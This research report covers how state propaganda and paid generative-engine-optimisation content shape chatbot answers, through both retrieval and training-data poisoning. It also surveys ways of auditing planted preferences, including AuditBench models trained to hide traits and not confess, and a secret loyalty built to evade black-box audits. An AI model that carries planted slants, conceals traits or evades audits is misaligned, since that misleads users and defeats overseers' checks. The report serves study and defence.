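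Whether propaganda enters training data can also depend partly on technical accidents. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names, built many of its pages so that the text loads only in a visitor's browser, so Common Crawl saved them without any text. The firms' press releases were ordinary pages, and Llama could reproduce one from a Chinese state broadcaster almost word for word.

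DFRLab expects the Pravda pages to "almost certainly" skew future models, citing the finding that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. This is too confident because, unlike a backdoor, a claim about Ukraine has to compete with a great deal of other reporting. Filters would also remove many of the pages. At the 5.5% pass rate that Graf and colleagues measured for pages with planted comments, about 2,200 of the 40,000 would remain, spread over many subjects, though news articles may pass more often. An obscure claim found only on Pravda pages could still pass the filters and have nothing in the training data to contradict it.

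Pravda could also reach training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia editors have cited the network's sites as sources.

### Whether Pravda was built for AI

The evidence that the network targets AI is circumstantial. The network publishes thousands of articles a day but has almost no readers. One of its English sites had about 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard, and its accounts on X had 23 followers on average. Chatbots and crawlers would be an obvious target for such a site.

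Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) and NewsGuard both quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This shows that at least one person working for the Russian side had the idea of using such narratives to influence AI. But neither report shows that he runs the Pravda network.

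The network also started seven months before the release of ChatGPT, so it was probably not created to influence chatbots, although its operators could have adopted that goal later. Another plausible aim is to rank highly in search engines, since Viginum found that the sites use standard techniques to do so. A contractor paid for volume would also publish as much as the network does. Alyukov and colleagues note that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and reports that Pravda has infected Western AI might help them do so.

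### When the source disappears

Readers of a state newspaper can usually find out who publishes it, but a model trained on the newspaper can restate its views without naming or linking to the source. Waight and colleagues compare this to laundering, because a government's message comes out looking like neutral information. Users have no particular reason to doubt the message, and the chatbot's developer may not know where it came from.

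When a chatbot retrieves a page, the user can at least check the link, but chatbots seldom explain what the linked source is. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers cited Pravda without supporting the false claim. Only one of these identified Pravda as a source of disinformation, and ten presented its stories as one side of "conflicting reports".

Users may also pass the slant on under their own names. Waight and colleagues examined political requests that Chinese speakers had sent to ChatGPT and found that half were for text such as school essays and work documents. A teacher or colleague who reads the result may not know that a chatbot was involved. None of these studies measured whether the slant changed anyone's opinions, though Waight and colleagues cite other experiments in which language models persuaded people.

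The harm is likely to be greatest in smaller languages. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot of text with consistent wording, in a language that has little other training data and that few people use outside the country. State media in Turkmen fits this description, unlike state media in English. People who speak only Turkmen also can't ask the same question in English and notice that the answers differ.

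Even specialists can find it difficult to trace the sources. For *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of how chatbots answer questions about Iran in Persian, Gazzetta tried to classify every website the chatbots cited by who runs and funds it. It could not classify 7.3% of the citations, most of which led to anonymous, recently registered Persian sites. Removing all state media from the training data would also have drawbacks, since Uyghur would lose more than a sixth of its text and Māori would lose the output of an independent public broadcaster.

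## Products: paid influence on recommendations, and its harms

Sellers have even more to gain than governments when a chatbot repeats their message without naming the source, because buyers tend to trust advice more than advertising. A chatbot's recommendation carries no advertising label and can reach everyone who asks about the product. An executive at one generative engine optimisation (GEO) firm said that people trust chatbots' answers because they don't know they are seeing an advertisement, according to 环球网's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒*, which reproduces a report by CCTV, China's state broadcaster. GEO firms mainly sell influence over the pages that chatbots retrieve. There is much less evidence that sellers have changed what models learn in training.

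### What a recommendation is worth

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, estimated how people react when a chatbot recommends a brand. They matched volunteers' web browsing with the same people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They looked at users who had shown no recent interest in the brand, and compared the week after the answer with earlier weeks:

| Within seven days, the user | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Increase, in points | Increase after a passing mention |
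|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Interest in similar brands that the same answers did not name rose by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the increases don't just reflect a general wish to shop, but some users may already have been leaning towards the recommended brand when they asked. The researchers could not see purchases and did not disclose the number of volunteers. Both work for Scrunch AI, which sells such analyses.

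These figures give a rough idea of what a planted preference might be worth. If poisoning made a chatbot recommend HP in 3 more of every 100 answers about printers, a million such answers would contain 30,000 extra recommendations. At the rate in the table, those would lead to about 300 extra visits to retailers' pages for HP. A slant this small is worth little for a cheap product, but it could pay off if each sale is very profitable or the chatbot answers many millions of questions.

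### The wristband that did not exist

On 15 March 2026, CCTV's annual consumer rights programme showed how cheaply someone can influence a chatbot's answers. An industry insider bought generative engine optimisation (GEO) software on a shopping site and invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9. The software wrote more than ten promotional articles, with made-up user feedback and a score that ranked the wristband first in its industry, and posted two of them online. When the insider asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9 two hours later, the chatbot repeated the invented claims of "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life", and said the wristband suited older people and health enthusiasts.

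That question was about a product nobody else had written about, so the planted text had no competition. In a harder test, the insider published eleven articles over three days (eight expert reviews, two industry rankings and one user review), then asked for health wristband recommendations without naming the Apollo-9. Two chatbots recommended it and ranked it near the top. CCTV did not report how many chatbots the insider tried, so we can't tell how often the method works.

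Three-month GEO packages cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project. One provider told CCTV that his firm had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any platform. *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么* (宋 and 王, 2026) reports that disreputable providers pay only about ten to a few tens of yuan for each article.

Estimates of the industry's size are much less reliable. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* cites almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) for China in 2025. Caixin Global cites a forecast that the GEO market will grow by 33% a year to $7.3 billion in 2031, which implies about $1.3 billion in 2025. If that forecast covers the whole world, the estimate for China alone is about four times the implied world total for 2025.

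### Retrieval or training

The speed of the Apollo-9 test suggests that the chatbot found the product through retrieval rather than training. Two hours is far too short for a developer to train and release a model, and the chatbot cited an article posted that morning. The provider with 200 clients also said that his firm has to keep publishing because the chatbots' algorithms change every week, whereas a preference in a model's weights would last until the developer trained or released a new version. According to The Star, within about a week of the broadcast most chatbots began to say that the wristband was not real, which also suggests that their developers did not need to retrain them.

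*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and that Alibaba said such techniques had not affected the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement could be true even if Qwen had retrieved the planted articles and recommended the wristband.

Neither CCTV's investigation nor the fines that followed it showed that a seller had changed a major model's weights. Some accounts still attribute the false recommendations to poisoned training data, including the machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China*. A seller could have changed a model's weights without being detected, because outsiders rarely have the clean baseline they would need to recognise the change.

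The same articles could still affect later models. Crawlers can store them, and the quality filters researchers have tested do not check whether a page is true. Deleting an article may come too late, as reposts and cached copies can keep spreading a false claim after the original is gone (陈 and 朱, 2026, *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*).

GEO articles are also varied and openly recommend the product, which might help a model learn a preference in training and keep it through post-training. The insider told CCTV that the method works best with many articles written from different angles, because chatbots compare sources.

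The planted articles are unlikely to benefit the Apollo-9, because news reports about the hoax probably now outnumber them. A future model should therefore learn that the product is fake, although Mayne and colleagues found that models can learn to treat claims as true even when their training text explicitly denies them. But most paid promotion probably never attracts a correction.

Deliberately poisoning a model's training data looks like a poor investment for now. Graf and colleagues shifted their largest model's preference by 11.2 points before fine-tuning, using about 520,000 planted tokens, roughly the length of 1,000 short articles. At 30 yuan each, these articles would cost 30,000 yuan, nearly as much as the most expensive GEO package. If filters let through only 5.5% of them, as they did with planted comments, the cost would exceed 500,000 yuan. Fine-tuning then removed most of the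 shift. A seller would also have to wait for a new model to find out whether any effect remained, whereas GEO can produce a result the same day.

Better defences against GEO could change this. *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* (寻空, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, announced in October 2026 that its search service would filter out GEO manipulation, but cautions that the filter may not catch everything. If such filters work, some sellers may turn to poisoning training data, which a filter on search results would not stop.

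### The advantage of known brands

Language models already tend to favour well-known brands, and a planted preference would add to that slant. The models that Chu and Hou tested always chose the known brand from lists of otherwise identical products, for USB cables and batteries as well as skincare. Chu and Hou also cite Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), who found that established coffee machines dominated recommendations even when their rivals had equal specifications, and Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2024), who found that models favoured global brands of shoes and clothing over local ones.

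The advantage disappears quickly when the model has other information. When an invented brand had clearly better specifications, the models still picked the real one in only 1.7% to 4.6% of trials. Advertising copy can have a similar effect without any improvement in the product. Chu and Hou gave an invented brand and a real one the same specifications and added persuasive text only to the invented one:

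| Text added to the invented brand | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of scientific or expert support | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| Praise from customers | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Limited supply | 0% | 32% | 1% |

The percentages show how often models chose the invented brand, compared with about 4% without the added text. A fabricated clinical trial counted as scientific support. On average, such claims had the same effect as 0.17 extra stars or a 15.3% discount. Stronger claims made GPT-4o-mini choose the invented brand 92% of the time but reduced Claude's rate to 9%.

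These results suggest that a planted preference, like a well-known name, would have little effect when the prompt describes the products. It should matter more when the model answers from memory, since the model can't recommend a brand it doesn't recall, however high its rating. Models may often answer from memory even when they can search. Claude Opus 5.5 never used its search tool in Parikh's spot check of 42 product categories.

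Poisoning that favours a famous brand would also be hard to notice, because the model already favours such brands. Poisoning that favours an unknown brand would have to overcome the model's preference for famous ones, and the sudden change would look more suspicious.

### Whether buyers notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people follow slanted recommendations and whether they notice the slant. In the study, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

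| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

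The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Most participants noticed no bias, so they scored zero. When the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting. The labels produced no statistically significant reduction in how often participants chose sponsored books.

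Putting sponsored books first in a chat raised their share only slightly above chance, while persuasive wording roughly tripled it. A poisoned model might therefore influence few buyers if it only names HP first, but many more if it has learned to argue for HP. Most poisoning experiments have measured which answer a model prefers, not how persuasively it writes.

Salvi and colleagues instructed their chatbots to promote certain books, and the chatbots could adapt their arguments to each reader. Their figures are therefore probably close to an upper limit for poisoned models. The participants also had little at stake, and between 61% and 70% of each group later chose one dollar over the book. People who care so little about which book they get may be easier to sway than someone buying a printer.

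### Harm to buyers, rivals and trust

Buyers lose out when a slanted answer leads them to a worse product than they would otherwise have chosen. The e-book experiment did not measure this harm, since the sponsored books were chosen at random and should have been as good as the rest. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring it. In its shopping test, one product met all of a buyer's requirements and each alternative failed one of them. The researchers then added misleading cues to an alternative, such as high sales figures or a false link to a leading brand. Models frequently chose the inferior option in shopping, recruitment and research paper review.

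False claims in recommendations can harm people's health and legal interests as well as their finances. The Apollo-9's invented features included a blood glucose monitor that needed no blood sample, and the chatbot recommended the wristband to older people. Someone with diabetes who relied on such a device could be in danger. 陈 and 朱 give the example of a law firm that invents its ranking or the number of cases it has handled, which could lead clients to pay more or delay asserting their rights.

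Paid influence harms rivals because a list of recommendations has few places. 北京青年报 describes an obscure brand of baijiu, a Chinese spirit, that planted claims that it outscored the famous brands Moutai and Wuliangye. Several AI platforms then included it in their top ten. Sellers can also attack rivals directly. The operator of the software in the CCTV test said companies that cannot raise their own ranking can still use it to smear competitors. Caixin Global reports that some GEO services help listed companies plant damaging information about competitors. These services also promise, it says, that 80% to 90% of investors who ask a chatbot about the client's earnings will see the client's version.

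Even honest firms may feel they have to take part. In another experiment, Chu and Hou gave scientific-sounding claims to one of nine invented brands, and the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. The real brand's share was 55% when three invented brands made such claims and 94% when all nine did. When only some invented brands made such claims, the others received no recommendations. Each invented brand therefore had a reason to make them, but gained almost nothing once all nine had done so.

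A rival may not know why its sales are falling. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) found that 89% of visits to a store after a chatbot's recommendation carried no sign of the chatbot, and more than half followed a web search. Since the store receiving these customers can't see what sent them, a rival losing them has even less information.

There is less evidence about the effect on trust. The Star reports that some Chinese internet users trusted chatbots less after the CCTV programme. Salvi and colleagues tested a similar reaction by telling participants which books were sponsored and letting them choose again between the book and the dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points after a persuasive chat and by 3.2 points after a neutral one. After an ordinary search, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. People may mind hidden promotion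 more when it comes from a chatbot. If they respond by distrusting all recommendations, that will also harm honest sellers and developers.

### The law that binds sellers

When CCTV broadcast its investigation, China already had laws against false advertising but no specific rules on GEO services. The next day, the national market regulator promised to investigate the abuses shown in the programme, according to *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches* (Zhang, 2026). The internet regulator later made "AI data poisoning" a priority of an enforcement campaign, 北京青年报 reports.

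*6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that regulators in Beijing's Chaoyang district fined Baifu, a GEO firm, 50,000 yuan in June 2026. Baifu had displayed six fake award plaques in its office and published articles claiming a 49% market share and an overall score of 99.6, partly to improve its own ranking in AI search. It also used chatbots to write articles for clients, placed them through media agents without checking their accuracy, and signed contracts to get clients into the top three or top five.

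Baifu said that the penalty concerned only its own publicity. In October, in a second case involving a similar method, Shenzhen regulators fined a small GEO provider 50,000 yuan. The provider had probed chatbots to learn what they tend to cite, invented industry scores and posted them on several social platforms. IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports that the regulators treated this as false publicity under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and provisions on online competition. Each fine was about one and a half times the price of the most expensive three-month package, which may not deter a firm with hundreds of clients.

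陈 and 朱 explain that publishing an invented ranking or score can be illegal even if no AI system cites it and no consumer is deceived. A case that a seller technically disrupted an AI service is harder to make, because the regulator must show what the seller did and what effect it had. Clients who order false claims can be liable, and so can GEO firms that invent claims or knowingly help to spread them.

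True but one-sided text is harder to deal with. A seller could publish hundreds of accurate articles about a product's strengths, none of them misleading on its own. 陈 and 朱 consider it unsettled when such a campaign becomes misleading. China's Advertisement Law may offer another approach, since it requires advertisements to be identifiable. Law professor Xie Yongjiang, quoted in The Star, considers GEO a form of "stealth advertising" that might already break that rule.

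The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and under the commission's endorsement guides, advertisers should disclose payments that readers wouldn't expect. A separate US rule bans fake consumer reviews, including AI-written ones. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also bans fake reviews, as well as paid articles that readers would take for independent journalism. A real seller who published reviews like the Apollo-9's for American or European buyers would probably break these rules.

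These laws could apply to a false article that a seller plants for training as readily as to one planted for retrieval, provided that consumers can read it. In China, regulators could punish the article without tracing it into a model, which is nearly impossible for outsiders. But an unsupported opinion, such as "HP printers are better than Epson printers", is harder to prove false, and researchers have planted preferences with this kind of text. A contractor who keeps marking pro-HP answers as better may publish nothing that consumers read, so it's doubtful that advertising law would apply. A regulator could allege technical interference instead, but would need the developer's records to link the ratings to the model's answers.

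## Finding a planted preference after release

A planted preference can be hard to find, even though it affects everyone who asks about the subject. A tester has to think of the subject first, and then show that the answers differ from those the model would have given without the planted text. Researchers have found planted preferences in models built for such tests, but they mostly relied on access that outsiders don't have to commercial chatbots.

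### Why ordinary checks miss it

A tester can look for a backdoor by searching for an odd phrase that sharply changes a model's behaviour. A preference planted without a trigger has no such phrase, so the tester has to search through subjects, and the poisoner could have chosen any product, company or country. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) call this an asymmetry in *Distill to Detect*, because the poisoner knows the subject and can check that the model looks normal on everything else, while the tester has to guess what the subject is.

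Standard benchmarks rarely reveal a planted preference. Alber and colleagues' poisoned medical models scored about as well as clean ones, and few benchmarks test which products a model recommends. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden traits in language models and tested three of them, including one that promotes itself, on four benchmarks for following instructions and formatting. The three kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on average, and harmless fine-tuning can easily cause as large a drop.

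Reading the answers one at a time doesn't help much. A reviewer can check whether the model got a printer's price right, but "HP is a good choice for most homes" is a reasonable answer whether or not someone planted it, so the slant shows only in how often the model recommends HP.

There is no agreed standard for how often an unpoisoned model should recommend a given product. Recommending every printer equally often makes no sense if one is better. Market share is a poor standard too, because the presumably unpoisoned models that Parikh tested often moved away from market leaders when they gave advice. Asked to name a bank or an electric car, they usually said Chase or Tesla, but when asked for a recommendation they usually picked Ally Bank or Hyundai. Models from many laboratories share these preferences, which makes them less suspicious than if they appeared in only one chatbot. An odd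 preference is therefore not evidence of poisoning by itself.

Agreement with other models doesn't rule out poisoning either. Developers train on much of the same web text, so a successful campaign could shift several models at once, and a tester who compared them would not notice the shift.

Comparing the model with a clean baseline, a version trained without the poison, would show whether the poison caused the preference. Outsiders can't train this baseline without the data and a great deal of computing power, and even the developer must already suspect the right text to know what to leave out. Developers keep versions of a model from before fine-tuning, which can serve as baselines for poison added later. These versions are little use for finding pretraining poison, because they were already trained on it.

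### How many answers a test needs

Suppose that a clean model would recommend HP and Epson equally often, and that poisoning has raised HP's share to 53%, a shift about as large as the one that SFT left in the mirrored-sentence scores of Graf and colleagues' largest model. The number of independent answers needed to tell 53% from an even split is

*n* = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47))² / 0.03² ≈ 2,200

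The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the true split is even (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 53% (80% power). Larger shifts take far fewer answers:

| HP's true share | Answers needed for one pair of brands | Answers needed for all pairs of 100 brands |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 2,200 | 10.8 million |
| 55% | 780 | 3.9 million |
| 60% | 190 | 960,000 |
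| 70% | 47 | 230,000 |

The last column is for a tester who has no particular brand in mind. A hundred competing brands form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If someone has poisoned five of those pairs and the rest are evenly split, the test should find four of the five, along with about 247 false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% would take a stricter threshold, which would raise the number of answers needed to detect a 53% share to about 7,700 per pair, or 38 million in all. Real brands are also rarely evenly split, so the test would flag many pairs for preferences that nobody planted.

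A clean baseline would solve that problem, but the tester would have to sample it as well. Telling 53% from 50% would then take about 4,400 answers from each model.

All of these figures assume independent answers, but repeating one prompt does not produce them. Parikh's models usually repeated themselves when asked to name a brand, so a tester who sent the same prompt 2,200 times would mostly collect copies of one answer and learn little about what other shoppers see.

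Small changes in wording can change a model's answer. Parikh cites research in which paraphrases of the same shopping request led to few of the same recommendations. He also found that base models favour whichever brand comes first in a list, so he showed them every list in both orders.

If a tester asks *k* differently worded questions *m* times each, the variance of the measured share is approximately

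*B* / *k* + *W* / (*k* × *m*)

Here *B* is the variance of HP's share between wordings, and *W* is the variance between repeats of the same wording. Extra repeats shrink only the second term. Suppose HP's share is close to 50% overall but has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between wordings. Asking 22 questions 100 times each then produces 2,200 answers that are only as informative as about 200 independent ones.

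A tester with access to the model's probabilities can read HP's share for each question directly, which removes the second term. In this example, about 225 differently worded questions, each run once, would be as precise as 2,200 independent answers. Searching through many brands therefore takes far fewer queries, but the tester still needs a baseline.

### What outsiders can test

Outsiders usually have only black-box access, meaning they can send questions and read the answers. Without a baseline, they can compare a model with itself. Waight and colleagues did this by asking commercial models the same political questions in different languages. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* notes that this comparison doesn't require access to the models' internals.

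Comparing a model's answers across languages reveals a slant only if the slant is stronger in one language than in others. A printer company that planted text in all of its customers' languages might shift the answers equally in each, leaving no gap. A gap can also arise without planted text, since people who write in different languages buy different products.

A tester can also compare a model with its previous version. If the new release starts recommending an obscure printer, the cause could be a change in the training data, the post-training or the system prompt. The tester needs enough recorded answers from the old version, because the developer may have withdrawn it. The comparison misses any preference that both versions share.

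Tests for memorised text, like the one Waight and colleagues used on state media phrases, are less useful for finding a planted preference. The tester must already have a suspect text, and a hundred differently worded reviews might shift a preference without the model memorising any of them.

### Tracing an answer to training data

An investigator who can search the training data can work backwards from a suspicious answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two ways to do this, by matching the answer's exact wording or by estimating how much each training text influenced the model.

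*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that matches a model's answers against trillions of training tokens. It looks for the longest stretches that appear word for word in the data, so rewording can defeat it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with some names changed. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source first much less often than a competing method did, because every changed name broke up the match.

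A planted recommendation is probably even harder to find. A model that has learned to favour HP from many different reviews can express the preference in new words, and any phrase that does match the reviews, such as "reliable and easy to use", will also appear on thousands of unpoisoned pages.

Influence estimates don't depend on matching words. They use gradients, which measure how strongly a quantity responds to a small change in each of the model's weights. If *L* is the log-odds that the model favours HP over Epson, a training step of size η on a text *z* changes *L* by approximately

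Δ*L* ≈ η × ∇*L* · ∇log p(*z*)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. Texts with high values push the model towards HP. Calculating these values for a whole corpus takes an enormous amount of computing, but *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* reports a refined method that searched over 160 billion pretraining tokens for a model with 8 billion weights.

Estimates of which training texts caused a behaviour are not very reliable. According to *Concept Influence*, they often favour texts that share words with the answer, and a simple keyword search can find the source of a fact about as well. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed training texts or gave them more weight. The estimates are also hard to check on a real corpus because, as *Where Did It Go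 Wrong?* (2025) notes, nobody knows which texts actually caused a behaviour. Researchers therefore test them on data they have poisoned themselves.

Even perfect estimates of how much each training text influenced a model would not show which texts were planted. A paid review and a happy customer's review can push the model in the same direction by the same amount. If 10,000 short comments each contributed a little, none would stand out.

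### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An investigator with access to a model's weights and internal states (white-box access) can look for a planted preference without guessing its subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a simple method. The researchers ran a fine-tuned model and the original on 10,000 ordinary web texts, subtracted one model's internal states from the other's over the first five tokens, and averaged the differences.

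They then converted the averages into words. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking, the words included "culinary", and for one that had learned to favour cats from lists of numbers, they included "cat" and "kitty". An AI agent with these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as an agent that could only question the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

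Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed these traces. This seriously limits their use for finding poison, which would normally be a small part of a varied dataset.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the next-token scores of the original and fine-tuned models. At each position in ordinary web text, they listed the tokens whose scores had risen most after fine-tuning, then counted which tokens appeared in the most lists. This worked better than comparing internal states at every mixture they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning text. On models with many planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of them. The method needs scores from the original model as well as the fine-tuned one, but not internal states from either. Both models must split text into the same tokens.

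Neither method would find a preference planted in pretraining, because the original model already has it and the comparison would show no difference. An investigator could instead compare the suspect model with another developer's model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B by looking for features, patterns in a model's internal states that each correspond to a concept.

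They reserved part of the analysis for features found in only one of the two models, and did not choose a subject to look for in advance. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama, among others. They could turn censorship of sensitive Chinese topics on and off by strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature. In a test with invented data, their method found more of the real differences than a standard version did, but generally produced more false positives. It would also miss any slant that both models had picked up from the same web text.

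Further fine-tuning can also test for a hidden behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while changing only a small share of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the hidden behaviour should learn it more easily than one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven of the AuditBench models, including one that opposes AI regulation, from the original model. It also worked on five simpler models that ten kinds of prompting had failed to distinguish from clean ones.

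For some of these tests, Kane and colleagues had no clean model and instead compared how easily one model learned several different behaviours. A tester could train one copy of a chatbot to praise HP and another to praise Epson, and see which learns faster. But a chatbot would presumably also learn faster to praise a brand that it favours for innocent reasons. The tester also has to suspect HP already. Kane and colleagues have not yet tried the method in a realistic audit.

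### Recovering a hidden preference as text

Fine-tuning data can pass on a preference that nobody would notice by reading it, as subliminal learning shows. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, from September 2026, introduces SALVE, a method that tries to put such a preference into words. It looks for the system prompt that would make an unmodified model most likely to write the data:

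1. The researchers put 128 adjustable vectors, which act like invented words, where the system prompt would normally go. They tune these until the model gives the dataset's answers as high a probability as possible.
2. They ask the model to repeat its system prompt in ordinary language.
3. They build up the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best fit the dataset.

They tried this on number lists written by models instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also asked the model to put the vectors into words succeeded in 17, while methods without that step never did.

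SALVE also recovered preferences from datasets that had failed to pass them on to a student model. A developer could therefore discover a preference that one training method does not pass on but another would. The researchers also selected ordinary preference pairs to make models flatter users or behave maliciously. SALVE recovered a recognisable description of the trait for almost all of the five models trained on these pairs.

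The method needs the fine-tuning dataset, not just the released model, so outsiders can rarely use it. The researchers tested it only on data they had built to carry a trait. Some recovered texts contained invented details, such as a mention of carbohydrates in one about flattery. A single prompt may also capture only the strongest effect in a dataset, so it could miss a mild preference for HP in a large, varied dataset.

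Hadley and Gultepe found a different trace in number lists. When they altered the teacher's internal states to give it a preference, the gradients from the lists pointed partly towards that preference, but they found no trace of it in the original model's internal states.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, some researchers plant a trait in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. AuditBench automates this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden traits, including self-promotion, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

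The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool raised the rate to 58.0% by generating many different text openings for the model to continue outside the chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal states helped in some cases but did worse than the best prompting tools.

Success depended a lot on whether the trait appeared in ordinary conversation. The investigator reliably found self-promotion by chatting, but opposition to AI regulation appears only when someone mentions particular legislation. A preference for HP is more like opposition to regulation, because it appears only when printers come up.

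The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted and hidden the trait. Averaged across all tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents describing the trait and then lightly trained to hide it. It was 22.2% for models trained on example conversations and then trained harder to hide the trait, and no tool helped much with those. A dishonest contractor's example answers would resemble these conversations, but they wouldn't teach a model to hide anything.

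Talaei and colleagues used subliminal learning to make Llama 3.2 3B favour Fanta. The model then named Fanta in half of its answers about favourite sodas but almost never on other subjects. Two AI auditors, the AuditBench investigator and an agent called Petri, examined the model. They knew to look for a planted preference but had no hint that it involved drinks.

The researchers then trained a tiny add-on that made the original model imitate the suspect one. The add-on was too small to copy everything, so it mostly picked up the strongest consistent difference between the two models. This exaggerated the preference for Fanta, and the auditors found it far more often.

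Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to a politician that appears only under certain conditions, which makes it harder to find than an untriggered preference. The table gives the share of attempts that found each trait. The figures for AI regulation come from the models that were easiest to audit:

| Planted trait | Auditor | Questions alone | With help | Kind of help |
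|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for Fanta (Llama) | Petri | 33% | 100% | Comparison with the original model |
| Preference for Fanta (Llama) | AuditBench investigator | 17% | 67% | Comparison with the original model |
| Preference for Fanta (Qwen) | Petri | 8% | 47% | Comparison with the original model |
| Opposition to AI regulation | AuditBench investigator | 6% | 94% | Varied texts for the model to continue |
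| Loyalty to a politician | Fixed prompts | 0% | 0–17% | The politician's name |

These conditions were easier than a real audit. The auditors knew there was probably something to find, whereas most brands in a commercial model are presumably unpoisoned. If an auditor gave a developer ten guesses, at least nine would be wrong, and the developer would have to investigate them all the same. Talaei and colleagues also chose Fanta because the original model did not already favour it, so a planted preference for a more popular drink would have been harder to recognise.

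Auditors often reported preferences that nobody had planted. In about a quarter of sessions on the owl and Fanta models, they reported that the model favoured nuclear energy. At that rate, 30 sessions would almost certainly produce the claim at least once, so Talaei and colleagues counted how often independent sessions agreed. Before the comparison with the original model, this false finding was almost as common as Petri's correct one.

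Unmodified models could also appear loyal in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. When Petri was given both the politician and the conditions, the smallest unmodified model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the version trained to be loyal.

An auditor without a clean model for comparison can test a suspected preference by swapping the name in the prompts. Lamerton and Roger, who knew the full details of the planted loyalty, found loyal behaviour in 18% of responses to fixed prompts about the favoured politician, and in 4% to 8% when they substituted one of four others. The same check would be less informative for printers, because a model can favour HP over Epson without having been poisoned.

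The add-on might not work as well on poisoned data. Talaei and colleagues planted the preference by training the model to imitate a copy of itself that had been instructed to name Fanta, and they warn that data poisoning might change a model in more scattered ways. The method still worked after further training on mathematics, when 28 of 30 audits identified a model's preference for owls.

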